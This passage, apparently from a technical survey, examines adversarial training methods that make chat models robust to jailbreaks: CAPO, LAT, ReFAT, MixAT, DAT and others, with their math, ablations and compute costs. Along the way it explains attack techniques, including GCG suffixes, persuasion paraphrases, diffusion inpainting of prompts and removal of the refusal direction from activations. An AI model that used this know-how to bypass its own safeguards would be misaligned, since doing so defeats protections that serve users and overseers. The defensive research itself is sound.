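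The effect of the radius is less clear. They trained seven Gemma models with different values of $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ and compared their MMLU scores with the loss that GCG reached, where a higher loss means a more robust model. According to their main text, a larger radius and a smaller $\beta$ both increase robustness and reduce utility. The result for $\beta$ is consistent throughout. As $\beta$ rose from 0 to 0.5, the GCG loss fell from 6.1 to 0.8 and MMLU rose from about 25% to 38%. This also follows from the formula, since a smaller $\beta$ sets a larger target margin.

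The paper's appendix has the trend for the radius backwards. It reports that raising $\epsilon$ from 0.0125 to 0.1 lowered the GCG loss from about 14.9 to nearly 0 while MMLU rose from 0 to about 39%. Swapping the two ends would not fix this, because a radius of 0.1 would then go with an MMLU score of 0, and the main Gemma model trained at that radius scored 37.5%. Perhaps the sweep used a different $\beta$. The sweep shows that bad settings can destroy a model's usefulness, but it is a poor guide to choosing a radius.

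### The correlation with GCG loss

Evaluating a model with GCG takes much longer than running an embedding attack on it, so a reliable link between the two would also speed up testing. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between the loss under the embedding attack and the loss under GCG.

The sample size follows from these two numbers. For four data points, the two-sided p-value of a Pearson correlation is exactly $1 - r$, so $p = 0.0075$ gives $r = 0.9925$, which rounds to 0.99. With three points the p-value would be far higher, and with five it would be about 0.001. The correlation is therefore based on four models, all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. The two losses moved together as the settings changed, but this is little evidence about other models or attacks.

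A much larger test found a weaker relationship. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 33 open models with six methods, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. They counted a request as broken if any of 727 attack prompts succeeded. The success rate of embedding attacks had a linear correlation of 0.87 with this combined success rate.

Plain harmful requests, with no attack, ranked the models even better, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Much of the link between embedding attacks and text attacks may therefore reflect how cautious each model is in general. Both proxies are useful for deciding which checkpoint to test further, but neither shows that training against embedding attacks causes the resistance to text attacks. The comparison with and without perturbations is better evidence for that.

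### Targeted latent adversarial training

Embeddings are the model's first representation of a prompt. Each layer then adds its output to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that carries information from one layer to the next. Sheshadri and colleagues expected attacks on these later activations to reach more abstract concepts, and training against those attacks to do more to remove the circuits behind harmful answers.

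The method adds perturbations to the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B. It optimises all four together by projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues used on images, and limits the norm of the perturbation separately at each layer. It perturbs activations only at the positions of the prompt tokens, because the attacker and the model train on different answers to the same prompt.

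In CAT, the attack only makes the harmful answer more probable. In LAT, the attacker and the defender have mirror-image losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - p_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

The attacker therefore also pushes the refusal down, which opposes the toward loss directly. This removes the mismatch that CAT shares with R2D2.

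To protect harmless answers, Sheshadri and colleagues used a supervised loss for Llama 2 and a KL penalty for Llama 3. With $\theta^*$ for the frozen original weights, the penalty on a harmless prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)\;\|\;p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big]$$

Both versions use harmless prompts without perturbations. The supervised loss is simpler because it needs no second copy of the model. The penalty usually does less damage to a capable model, but it doesn't prevent all of it. The Llama 3 model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3% after LAT, while ordinary refusal training left the score unchanged.

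Sheshadri and colleagues chose the layers by trial and error. Perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and they settled on four roughly evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb. They set the perturbation limits by testing a range of values. They warn that results depend heavily on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation, and that training was stable only when they mixed in harmless data and handled invalid numerical values.

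*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) perturbs only the fourth layer of Llama 2 7B, which an earlier study had found worked best. To reduce computation, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trains small low-rank changes to the activations instead of the full weights, and computes the attack on a pruned copy of the model. Its experiments cover only language models used as classifiers, so they do not show how robust the method would make a chat model, though the savings in computation do not depend on the model being a classifier.

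Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to embedding-space training, and on Llama 2 the combination was the most robust on average across their attacks. This suggests that the deeper perturbations add protection that embedding perturbations alone don't provide. On Llama 3 they also tried an untargeted attacker, which steers the model away from refusing but not toward a particular harmful answer. The harmful target matters, because the resulting model was about as robust as the targeted version against some attacks and much less robust against others.

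### ReFAT: removing the refusal direction

Earlier interpretability work found that chat models represent refusal largely along one direction in the residual stream. If an attacker removes the component along this direction, the model often stops refusing. ReFAT uses this removal as the attack during training, so it doesn't have to search for one.

Yu and colleagues find the direction by comparing averages. For layer $l$, let $h^{(l)}(x)$ be the residual stream at the last token of the user's prompt, where the model is about to answer. The refusal feature is the mean over harmful prompts minus the mean over harmless ones:

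$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h^{(l)}(x)$$

Fine-tuning changes the activations, so a direction computed at the start would soon be out of date. ReFAT recomputes it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. Between these updates it does the following:

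1. Draw a batch of harmful requests with refusals and a batch of harmless requests with helpful answers.
2. With probability 0.5, remove the refusal feature from the activations of the harmful requests.
3. Train the model to give the refusals and the helpful answers.

ReFAT has no away loss. It adds no backward passes because it finds the direction using only forward passes. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

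The published description leaves the removal step ambiguous. When Yu and colleagues use removal as an attack on a finished model, they delete the component along the unit vector $\hat{r}$ and put the average value for harmless prompts in its place:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h + \bar{r}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The ReFAT paper says it omits the last term during training to save time, but its pseudocode subtracts the whole vector $r$ from the activations. Subtracting $r$ moves the average harmful prompt exactly onto the average harmless one, so it needs no correction. Omitting the last term instead sets the component along $r$ to zero, which is unusual for Llama 3 even on harmless prompts and degraded the model's output in early tests. Anyone who reimplements ReFAT has to choose between the two operations.

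Yu and colleagues compared removal probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and found that 0.5 gave the best balance between performance on attacked and plain requests. Training was most stable with removal in the last 75% or 50% of the layers, and they settled on layers 8 to 32 for Llama 3 and Mistral and 7 to 28 for Gemma. A single pass over the data worked best because longer training raised attack success. They trained LoRA matrices with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 32, or 8 for Gemma.

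As with CAPO, the perturbation improves robustness beyond what the training data achieves alone. Compared with training on the same data without the removal, including it lowered GCG's success rate from 28.3% to 13.3% on Llama 3, from 57.5% to 16.6% on Mistral and from 54.7% to 11.6% on Gemma.

### How close removal comes to the worst case

Adversarial training needs attacks close to the strongest possible. ReFAT removes the refusal feature instead of searching for such attacks, so its justification depends on whether real attacks work by suppressing that feature and whether removing it is nearly the worst change an attacker could make.

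Yu and colleagues took successful prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks, and measured how each attack shifted the average activation. In all three models, the shifts pointed away from the refusal feature far more than a random baseline would predict. The researchers then ran the attacked prompts but reset the refusal component to its average value for the original harmful requests. This made the attacks largely ineffective and barely changed the models' general test scores. Most of these attacks therefore depend on suppressing the refusal feature.

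To test how close the refusal feature is to a worst-case perturbation, the paper compares it with 99 random vectors of the same length. Each vector was added to the residual stream and ranked by how much it shifted the model from refusing to complying. Refusal features from the last few layers ranked close to the worst. The score as printed is a ratio of two log-probabilities, which rises as refusal becomes less likely, so the intended score was presumably the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

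The test shows that the refusal feature does far more damage than the 99 random vectors, but not how close it is to the worst case. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, so random vectors will almost never come near the most damaging direction. Only a gradient search with the same limit on length could show how close the refusal feature comes. The result also applies only to the last few layers, while ReFAT removes the feature from most of the model.

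Results on trained models suggest that gradient-based training and feature removal address different weaknesses. Removing the refusal feature succeeded as an attack on 53.3% of requests to the original Llama 3, 36.5% after CAT, 45.0% after LAT and 10.4% after ReFAT. Yu and colleagues did not test a gradient-based activation attack on a ReFAT model, but they found GCG prompts that still worked on one. These prompts often led the model to answer in another language or in heavy slang, very different from the English instructions that define the feature.

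Later methods try to make refusal less dependent on one direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction at random layers and token positions. The paper reports about 95% lower attack success. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that ReFAT and DeepRefusal only harden the model's existing refusal mechanism. Its own method repeatedly finds a direction whose removal disables refusal, then trains the model to refuse with that direction and all earlier ones removed, so the model has to develop additional ways of refusing.

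### Changes to CAT's objective

CAT and CAPO average the loss over all attacked prompts, so a few prompts on which the model is still weak can have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give these prompts more weight with a method called WARDEN. It leaves the attack unchanged and trains against the worst reweighting of the examples within a fixed distance of equal weights. In effect, an example with loss $L_i$ gets the weight

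$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}$$

The parameter $\tau$ controls how strongly training concentrates on the hardest examples. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, their weights are 45% and 55% at $\tau = 10$, but 12% and 88% at $\tau = 1$.

The reweighting strength needs to be set carefully. On Mistral, CAPO alone left an average attack success rate of 44.1% across direct requests and three kinds of attack. Recomputing the strength at every step lowered this to 20.6%, but one fixed setting raised it to 53.6%. On Zephyr, the recomputed version also lowered the attack success rate, but the model then answered only 47.5% of simple harmless requests, down from 97.5%. So CAPO's implicit protection of harmless answers can fail when the hardest examples dominate. These tests used 40 behaviours, so small differences are unreliable.

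*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* changes the embeddings themselves. Its variant of continuous adversarial training (CAT), called ER-CAT, penalizes variance in the embedding matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. On Vicuna, CAT lowered the model's win rate against an older reference model from 76.9% to 36.7%, while ER-CAT lowered it only to 65.1% but was slightly less robust than CAT. On Llama 3.1, ER-CAT had a lower win rate than CAT, 29.7% against 45.7%.

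The comparison is confounded because ER-CAT also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1. That change alone could preserve more of a model's usefulness but leave it somewhat less robust, which is the pattern on Vicuna. Varying the strength of the new penalty between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect. It is therefore unclear how much the penalty contributes.

### Why robustness could carry over to text

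The allowed perturbations probably don't include the real attacks, although that would be the simplest explanation. Swapping one token for another also changes an embedding, so a model that resisted every change up to a large enough radius would resist every swap, but the radii in use are probably too small. If they are fractions of an average embedding's length, the largest is 0.3, while two unrelated embeddings at right angles are about 1.4 lengths apart. A suffix also adds new tokens, and CAT only changes existing ones.

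A better explanation is that different inputs can have the same effect inside the model. A suffix changes the activations of the tokens after it, and a small perturbation of the request can change them similarly. The ReFAT experiments support this, since four very different attacks all suppressed the same feature. If training makes refusal robust to that internal change, it shouldn't matter whether real tokens or artificial embeddings caused it. This would also explain why attacks that work partly by other means still get through.

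*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* proves a version of the carry-over for a much simpler model. A linear transformer sees $N$ worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. During training, the attacker perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last $M$ raw inputs by up to $\rho$, which plays the part of a suffix. With $\sigma_i$ for the singular values of the embedding matrix, the expected error under attack satisfies

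$$R \le O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

For a given embedding matrix, the first term shrinks as the training radius grows. Training on perturbed embeddings therefore lowers an upper bound on the error from attacks on the raw input, even though those attacks don't change the embeddings directly.

The proof also shows that a large radius can make the model useless. In the formula for the trained model's prediction, $\epsilon^2$ appears inside a matrix inverse, so if the embedding matrix stays fixed and $\epsilon$ grows without limit, the prediction goes to zero for every input. The resulting model is perfectly robust but useless, like a chat model that refuses everything. The result makes the carry-over plausible, but it is an upper bound for a linear model on regression, so it doesn't show what radius a chat model needs or how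 much robustness to expect.

Hu and colleagues object that this kind of training covers only a neighbourhood of the prompts in the dataset. They distinguish two sources of error: failing to find the worst perturbation around a given prompt, and the gap between a small set of training prompts and everything that people might ask. Gradient steps handle the first well but do not address the second. As a result, a model may resist an optimised suffix but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into another language.

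The internal explanation for the carry-over weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, even though distant prompts can still produce similar activations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Mistral with CAT, GCG's success rate fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, but the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, fell only from 90% to 77.5%. A larger radius would not obviously help, since a translation usually changes nearly every token and often the number of tokens. The more direct remedy is to train on more varied harmful prompts. MixAT does this by adding text attacks to CAT, and Hu and colleagues do it with prompts from a diffusion language model.

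## Choosing the harmful prompts to train on

An embedding perturbation stays close to the prompt it starts from, so a trainer also has to choose good starting prompts. HarmBench and similar datasets phrase most harmful requests as commands, and a model can learn to refuse the phrasing instead of the content. When Xhonneux and colleagues chatted with R2D2 and their own models, the models refused commands but answered polite questions asking for the same harmful information.

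They then reworded HarmBench's requests politely. The polite versions succeeded 12.5% of the time on R2D2, 15% on Mistral trained with CAT and 0% on Zephyr trained with CAT. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers found several unsafe answers that the judge had marked as safe. But politeness alone seems to be a minor weakness. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) measured 7.5% on R2D2 for the original commands, a difference of only two behaviours out of 40. Persuasive rewording with PAP succeeded far more often, on 65% of behaviours against R2D2 and 40% against the released Zephyr CAT model, which complied with only 2.5% of plain requests.

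One remedy is to add the missing phrasing to the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 harmful past-tense requests paired with refusals, along with ordinary conversations. They tested the model on 50 behaviours outside the training set and concluded that the defence works against past-tense requests. However, the model refused more borderline harmless requests as the share of refusals in the data grew. The fix also works only for rewordings the trainer already knows. MixAT and Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) instead generate many wordings automatically.

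### MixAT: perturbing rephrased requests

MixAT replaces some of the plain requests with paraphrases and perturbs the embeddings of both. For a request $x$, the attacker can reach

$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ contains the rephrasings of $x$ and $\delta$ is an embedding perturbation no longer than $\epsilon$. The paraphrases come from PAP, with one of its 40 persuasion techniques chosen at random each time. Dékány and colleagues picked PAP because it is cheap and produces varied prompts, but any text attack could supply the starting points.

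Each batch uses perturbed paraphrases with probability $\alpha$ and perturbed plain requests otherwise. The default is $\alpha = 0.5$, and at $\alpha = 0$ the method is CAT. It uses CAT's losses and most of its settings, but makes two passes over the training data instead of five.

A variant called DualAT uses the same ingredients without combining them:

$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{DualAT}}(x) = \mathcal{R}(x) \,\cup\, \{\,x + \delta \;:\; \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

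Each DualAT batch contains unperturbed paraphrases with probability $\alpha$ and perturbed plain requests otherwise, so the method never trains on perturbed paraphrases. At $\alpha = 1$, it is ordinary fine-tuning on paraphrases.

### What each part of MixAT contributes

Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B with both methods at values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Single runs on 40 behaviours are noisy, so the table averages the attack success rates over the nine mixed settings, from 0.1 to 0.9.

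| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed plain requests only (CAT, two passes) | 47.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Paraphrases only, no perturbation | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| DualAT, average of nine settings | 6.7% | 22.8% | 17.5% |
| MixAT, average of nine settings | 3.3% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| Perturbed paraphrases only (MixAT, $\alpha = 1$) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Training on paraphrases alone nearly stops PAP but leaves the model open to GCG. Training with perturbations alone nearly stops GCG but leaves the model open to PAP. DualAT handles both attacks reasonably well, but PAIR succeeds against it about as often as against CAT. Perturbing the paraphrases removes most of this weakness to PAIR.

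MixAT also perturbs more prompts than DualAT, which could explain part of its advantage. But DualAT still perturbs most of its harmful prompts at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.2 and 0.3, and PAIR succeeded against it on 35%, 60% and 50% of behaviours, compared with 2.5% against MixAT at all three values. The combination itself therefore seems to matter.

The best value of $\alpha$ is unclear. At 0.1, PAP's success rate had already fallen from 47.5% to 12.5%, so even a small share of paraphrases helps a lot. Above 0.3, the share of behaviours that at least one attack broke varied between 5% and 20% with no trend. Too many paraphrases may weaken refusals of plain harmful requests, which succeeded 7.5% of the time at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 1 but at most 2.5% at the other settings. The difference is only two or three behaviours, but keeping some plain requests in the training mix does no harm.

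MixAT is not reliably better than CAT against suffix attacks. GCG's success rate was 5% after MixAT and 20% after CAT on Llama 3.1 8B, but 22.5% and 7.5% on Llama 3 8B. On Mistral 7B the two were almost equal, at 40% and 37.5%. The CAT models trained for more than twice as many updates, which may partly explain these results.

Adding GCG suffixes to the training data is a more dependable fix. In this variant, 10% of the harmful prompts have a GCG suffix, 45% are paraphrases and 45% are plain requests, with embedding perturbations added to all of them. The suffix search runs for 100 rounds, compared with 500 in the evaluation. GCG's success rate fell from 12.5% to 2.5% on Zephyr and from 22.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3, but training took roughly eight times as long.

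Another ablation generated all the attacks in advance on the original model. On Llama 3, GCG's success rate rose from 22.5% to 40% and PAIR's from 2.5% to 30%. On Zephyr, PAIR's rose from 0% to 20%, while GCG's barely changed. PAP's paraphrases should remain effective as the weights change, because PAP doesn't use the target's gradients. The more likely cause is that the stored perturbations no longer work against the current model, although the static version may also have repeated the same paraphrases more often. Either way, computing the perturbations only once to save compute makes the model less robust.

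### Two sources of error

MixAT's paraphrases cover a fixed list of persuasion techniques. Hu and colleagues instead consider all the prompts that could lead to a harmful answer and ask how well a training set represents them.

Let $\ell^*$ be the loss under the worst allowed perturbation of a prompt, and $\hat\ell$ the loss under the perturbation that the attack actually finds. Write $q$ for the real distribution of prompts and harmful answers, and $D$ for the training set. Written out, the gap between the real risk and the one that training measures is

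$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell^*] - \mathbb{E}_D[\hat\ell] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\ell^*] - \mathbb{E}_D[\ell^*]}_{\text{unrepresentative prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[\ell^*] - \mathbb{E}_D[\hat\ell]}_{\text{weak inner attack}}$$

More gradient steps can reduce only the error caused by a weak attack, and even a perfect sample of prompts would not help a model trained against perturbations too weak to matter.

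Hu and colleagues also separate prompts by why they work. A data-specific prompt would naturally come before a harmful answer, so it tends to work on many models. A model-specific prompt, such as a GCG suffix, exploits one model's weights and usually transfers poorly. They use better sampling to deal with data-specific prompts and embedding perturbations to deal with model-specific ones.

### Drawing prompts from a diffusion language model

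To sample data-specific prompts, a trainer must work backwards from a harmful answer to the prompts that might precede it. An ordinary chat model generates text from left to right, so it directly provides only the probability of an answer given a prompt. A masked diffusion language model learns to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so it can keep the answer fixed and fill in the prompt. The Inpainting attack works this way. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) notes that this method needs neither special training nor access to the target's weights.

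DAT prepares its data once, before adversarial training begins:

1. Take a harmful behaviour from HarmBench's training data, together with a compliant answer.
2. Hide the prompt and have LLaDA-8B-Base, an open diffusion model, fill it in 1,000 times.
3. Run all 1,000 candidates on the model that will undergo training, and score its answers with StrongREJECT.
4. Keep the 16 candidates with the highest scores.

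This gives 1,600 prompts for 100 behaviours, from 100,000 candidates. The filter is necessary because many candidates are badly written or don't produce a harmful answer. Hu and colleagues say in their experimental set-up that they filter by StrongREJECT scores, but their method section and one ablation use the probability that the target model gives to the dataset's harmful answer. The two criteria could select different prompts, since a model may give a harmful answer that differs from the one in the dataset.

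Hu and colleagues then trained on the selected prompts with their modified version of CAT. For Llama 3 8B, they used 20 attack steps, a batch size of 8, six passes over the data and a learning rate of 0.0001.

### What the fidelity bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that a good enough diffusion model makes the training risk close to the real one. They assume that the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and that the diffusion model's prompts are within an average total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the real prompts for the same answer. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of prompts. Then

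$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ is the average worst-case loss over real prompts and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ is the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. The proof is short. For any single answer, two averages of a quantity between $-M$ and $M$ can differ by at most $2M$ times the distance between the distributions. Averaging over answers gives the result.

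The bound supports the general idea, but it is weak evidence about the models that Hu and colleagues trained. They don't estimate $\varepsilon$, which would require knowing the real distribution of harmful prompts. $M$ is finite only if the loss is clipped, because log-probabilities are unbounded, but their training drops CAT's cut-offs and their published settings include no clipping. The bound also compares averages over complete distributions, so it omits the error from using only 16 prompts per behaviour.

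Filtering causes a bigger problem. Keeping 16 candidates out of 1,000 discards 98.4% of the diffusion model's output, so the filtered distribution is about 0.984 away from the original one. Even if the diffusion model were excellent, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the triangle inequality would put the filtered prompts at least 0.93 away from the real distribution, and the bound could be no tighter than about $1.87M$. Two averages between $-M$ and $M$ can differ by at most $2M$, so this bound guarantees almost nothing.

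A low average would not be enough for security, because an attacker can search for the few prompts that work, however rare they are in natural text. Filtering for effective prompts therefore makes sense, even though the theorem then no longer applies to the training.

### DAT's ablations

Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with and without each component and attacked the resulting models on 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench, another benchmark of harmful requests.

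| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% |
| Perturbed original requests (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% |
| Perturbed diffusion prompts (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% |

The results fit the two-error explanation well. The perturbations provide nearly all the resistance to Best-of-N and most of the resistance to GCG, while the diffusion prompts provide nearly all the resistance to Inpainting. Only DAT does well against every attack.

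Using more prompts per behaviour also helped. As the number rose from 1 to 16, Inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%, while compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts stayed at about 40%. Hu and colleagues report 32% for DAT in their main comparison, also with 16 prompts, and don't explain the ten-point difference. The improvement from adding prompts is about three times as large as that difference.

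The quality of the prompts mattered at least as much. Training on the 16 best candidates out of 1,000 gave 78% robustness to Inpainting, compared with 39% for the 16 worst, after adjusting the models to equal compliance. A single good prompt per behaviour gave 46%, which was still higher than the result for the 16 worst.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the training prompts must come from the part of the distribution that naturally leads to harmful answers. A simpler explanation is that a model learns little from a prompt it already refuses. In that case, effective prompts from any source might work equally well, and the diffusion model would be useful mainly because it generates candidates with little compute.

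### How far DAT generalises

Inpainting is a favourable test for DAT because its training prompts were also generated by inpainting. The test behaviours come from a different benchmark, so the result shows that the model generalises beyond the training requests, but not that it resists rewording in general.

PAIR is a fairer test because neither CAT nor DAT trains on it. Compared with CAT, DAT lowered PAIR's success rate from 13% to 8% on Llama 3, which could be chance with 100 behaviours, and from 14% to 0% on Qwen2.5 14B. The Qwen result is clearer, but DAT used 40 attack steps there and CAT only 20, so the improvement could come from the stronger inner attack as well as the better prompts.

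The comparison between DAT and MixAT is also mixed. Hu and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model trained with MixAT and GCG samples. Inpainting succeeded on 77% of behaviours and PAIR on only 3%, a lower rate than PAIR achieved against DAT. They suggest that MixAT fails against Inpainting because it trains on model-specific attacks such as GCG. This can't be the full explanation, since 45% of that variant's harmful prompts are paraphrases written without reference to the target model. More likely, PAP's persuasion techniques and the diffusion model produce different kinds of prompts, and each training method protects best against the kind it uses. Hu and colleagues did not test DAT against PAP.

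Hu and colleagues developed DAT partly in response to translated and past-tense requests, but they tested neither. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later included translations in its comparison of DAT with targeted LAT, which perturbs internal activations. The table gives Qwen2.5 7B's average StrongREJECT scores out of 100, where lower is safer.

| Training | GCG | TAP | Translated requests | Requests disguised as code |
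|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 34.3 | 15.8 | 23.3 |
| Targeted LAT | 6.9 | 17.7 | 6.4 | 19.9 |
| DAT | 4.0 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 19.4 |

DAT was better against TAP, which rewrites requests, but almost no better against translations. Neither method helped much when the request was disguised as code.

Chen and colleagues argue that varied prompts aren't enough because DAT's perturbations still push the model towards one fixed harmful answer per behaviour. Their method has no target answer. It adds learned directions to the activations at layer 10 and measures how each one shifts the activations at layer 20. With $c_k$ for the average shift from direction $k$, the attacker maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix $C$ whose columns are these shifts:

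$$\|C\|_* \le \sum_k \|c_k\|_2$$

The two sides are equal only when the shifts are at right angles, so the attacker gains from making the shifts both large and different. The resulting model scored 6.3 on requests disguised as code, compared with 19.4 for DAT.

In an ablation, the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as all 512. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that variety matters more than the number of directions. But they did not test 64 similar or randomly chosen directions, so the comparison shows that 64 are enough without isolating the effect of variety.

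### Spending on prompts or on the inner attack

None of these studies divides a fixed training budget between prompts and the inner attack, and the best split depends on which attacks the trainer wants the model to resist.

If suffix attacks are the only concern, the perturbations should come first. On Llama 3, CAT reduced GCG's success rate to 4% using only the original requests, while diffusion prompts without perturbations left it at 20%. The inner attack doesn't need many steps, since CAPO worked about as well against GCG with one gradient step as with ten. Adding a small share of real GCG suffixes is probably the best use of any remaining compute, since it was the only addition here that lowered GCG's success rate on every model tested.

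Once a basic perturbation attack is in place, broadening the training prompts protects against rewording better than tuning the attack does. When Hu and colleagues varied the number of attack steps and the weight of the KL penalty, DAT resisted Inpainting better than CAT at every level of compliance.

The first few prompts bring most of the benefit, so a trainer can start with one or two effective rewordings per behaviour and add more as long as the results improve. It makes sense to generate many candidates and keep those that work on the model being trained, since filtering made a large difference in DAT. The candidates should come from more than one source, because PAP paraphrases gave little protection against Inpainting. At least one other source should stay out of training so that the final test measures resistance to unfamiliar wording.

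## Counting the compute

Published comparisons put R2D2's training compute at 36 to 1,700 times that of the methods that replaced its token search. Some measure passes through the model and others measure hardware time, and they use different figures for how long R2D2 trained. The most reliable figure comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who report that their own run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

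### Counting passes

A forward pass runs the model on one sequence, and a backward pass computes a gradient. Xhonneux and colleagues count both, assuming that each of the five GCG rounds in an R2D2 attack uses 512 forward passes to test swaps and one forward and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The attack therefore takes 5 × 513 = 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes. The ten gradient steps in a CAT or CAPO attack take 10 forward and 10 backward passes, so an R2D2 attack takes 128.5 times as many passes in total.

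For a whole training run, their formulas simplify to

$$\text{passes} = T\,(2b_u + 4b_h + b_h C)$$

where $T$ is the number of updates, $b_u$ and $b_h$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful examples per update, and $C$ is the number of passes per attack. A harmless example needs one forward and one backward pass for training. A harmful one needs two of each, because the toward and away losses use different answers.

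| Method | Updates | Harmless per update | Harmful per update | Passes per attack | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,000 | 224 | 32 | 2,570 | 165,632,000 |
| CAT | 780 | 54 | 8 | 20 | 234,000 |
| CAPO | 360 | 0 | 64 | 20 | 552,960 |

The paper's claim of 299 times less compute compares CAPO with R2D2. By the same totals, CAT uses 708 times less compute than R2D2. CAPO makes fewer than half as many updates as CAT but needs more passes, because it attacks all 64 examples in a batch while CAT attacks only eight.

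The totals for CAT and CAPO contain small errors. CAT's 54 harmless and 8 harmful examples add up to 62, but its batch size is 64. With 56 harmless examples, the ratio falls from 708 to 699. CAPO's total leaves out the forward passes through the frozen original model, but a trainer can run those once and store the results.

### The disputed length of R2D2's training

R2D2's total depends on the number of test cases and the number of updates, which are both uncertain. Under the interpretation that gives the smallest total, with eight test cases and 500 updates, the attacks need 500 × 8 × 2,570 passes, or about 10 million. This is a sixteenth of the total above.

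The reported 128 GPU-hours provide a check on these counts. For each possible setting, the table uses two timings for a GCG round, 2.4 seconds from HarmBench and 9.8 seconds from Xhonneux and colleagues. Its pass totals assume seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

| Test cases per update × updates | Total passes | Ratio to CAT | Ratio to CAPO | A100-hours at 2.4 s per round | A100-hours at 9.8 s per round |
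|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 500 | 10.4 million | 44 | 19 | 13 | 54 |
| 64 × 500 | 82.8 million | 354 | 150 | 107 | 436 |
| 32 × 2,000 | 165.6 million | 708 | 299.5 | 213 | 871 |

The assumptions behind the 299-fold claim don't fit the reported training time. At the slower speed, 2,000 updates would take 871 GPU-hours, nearly seven times what Mazeika and colleagues report. Even 500 updates would take 218 GPU-hours, still more than they report. Either the original run was smaller or its GCG code was much faster.

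At the faster speed, 64 test cases and 500 updates fit best. But 2,000 updates with 32 test cases would also fit if a GCG round took no more than 1.4 seconds, which is possible with efficient code or fewer than 512 swaps per round.

The citations don't settle the matter either. Xhonneux and colleagues cite the HarmBench repository for the batch size but give no separate source for the 2,000 updates. *MIXAT* also lists 2,000 updates for R2D2, next to the 16 hours from HarmBench, and may have taken that update count from the CAT paper. The paper and the released code may use different settings. Confirming this would require the configuration used to train the released model, so 128 GPU-hours is a safer basis for comparison than any count of passes.

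### Why passes and hours disagree

Sheshadri and colleagues compared R2D2 with targeted LAT in both passes and GPU-hours. Relative to refusal training without an attack, they count 6,558 times as many passes for R2D2 and 9 times as many for LAT. R2D2 therefore needs about 730 times as many passes as LAT, but they found it used only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. The average R2D2 pass must have taken about a twentieth as much GPU time as the average LAT pass.

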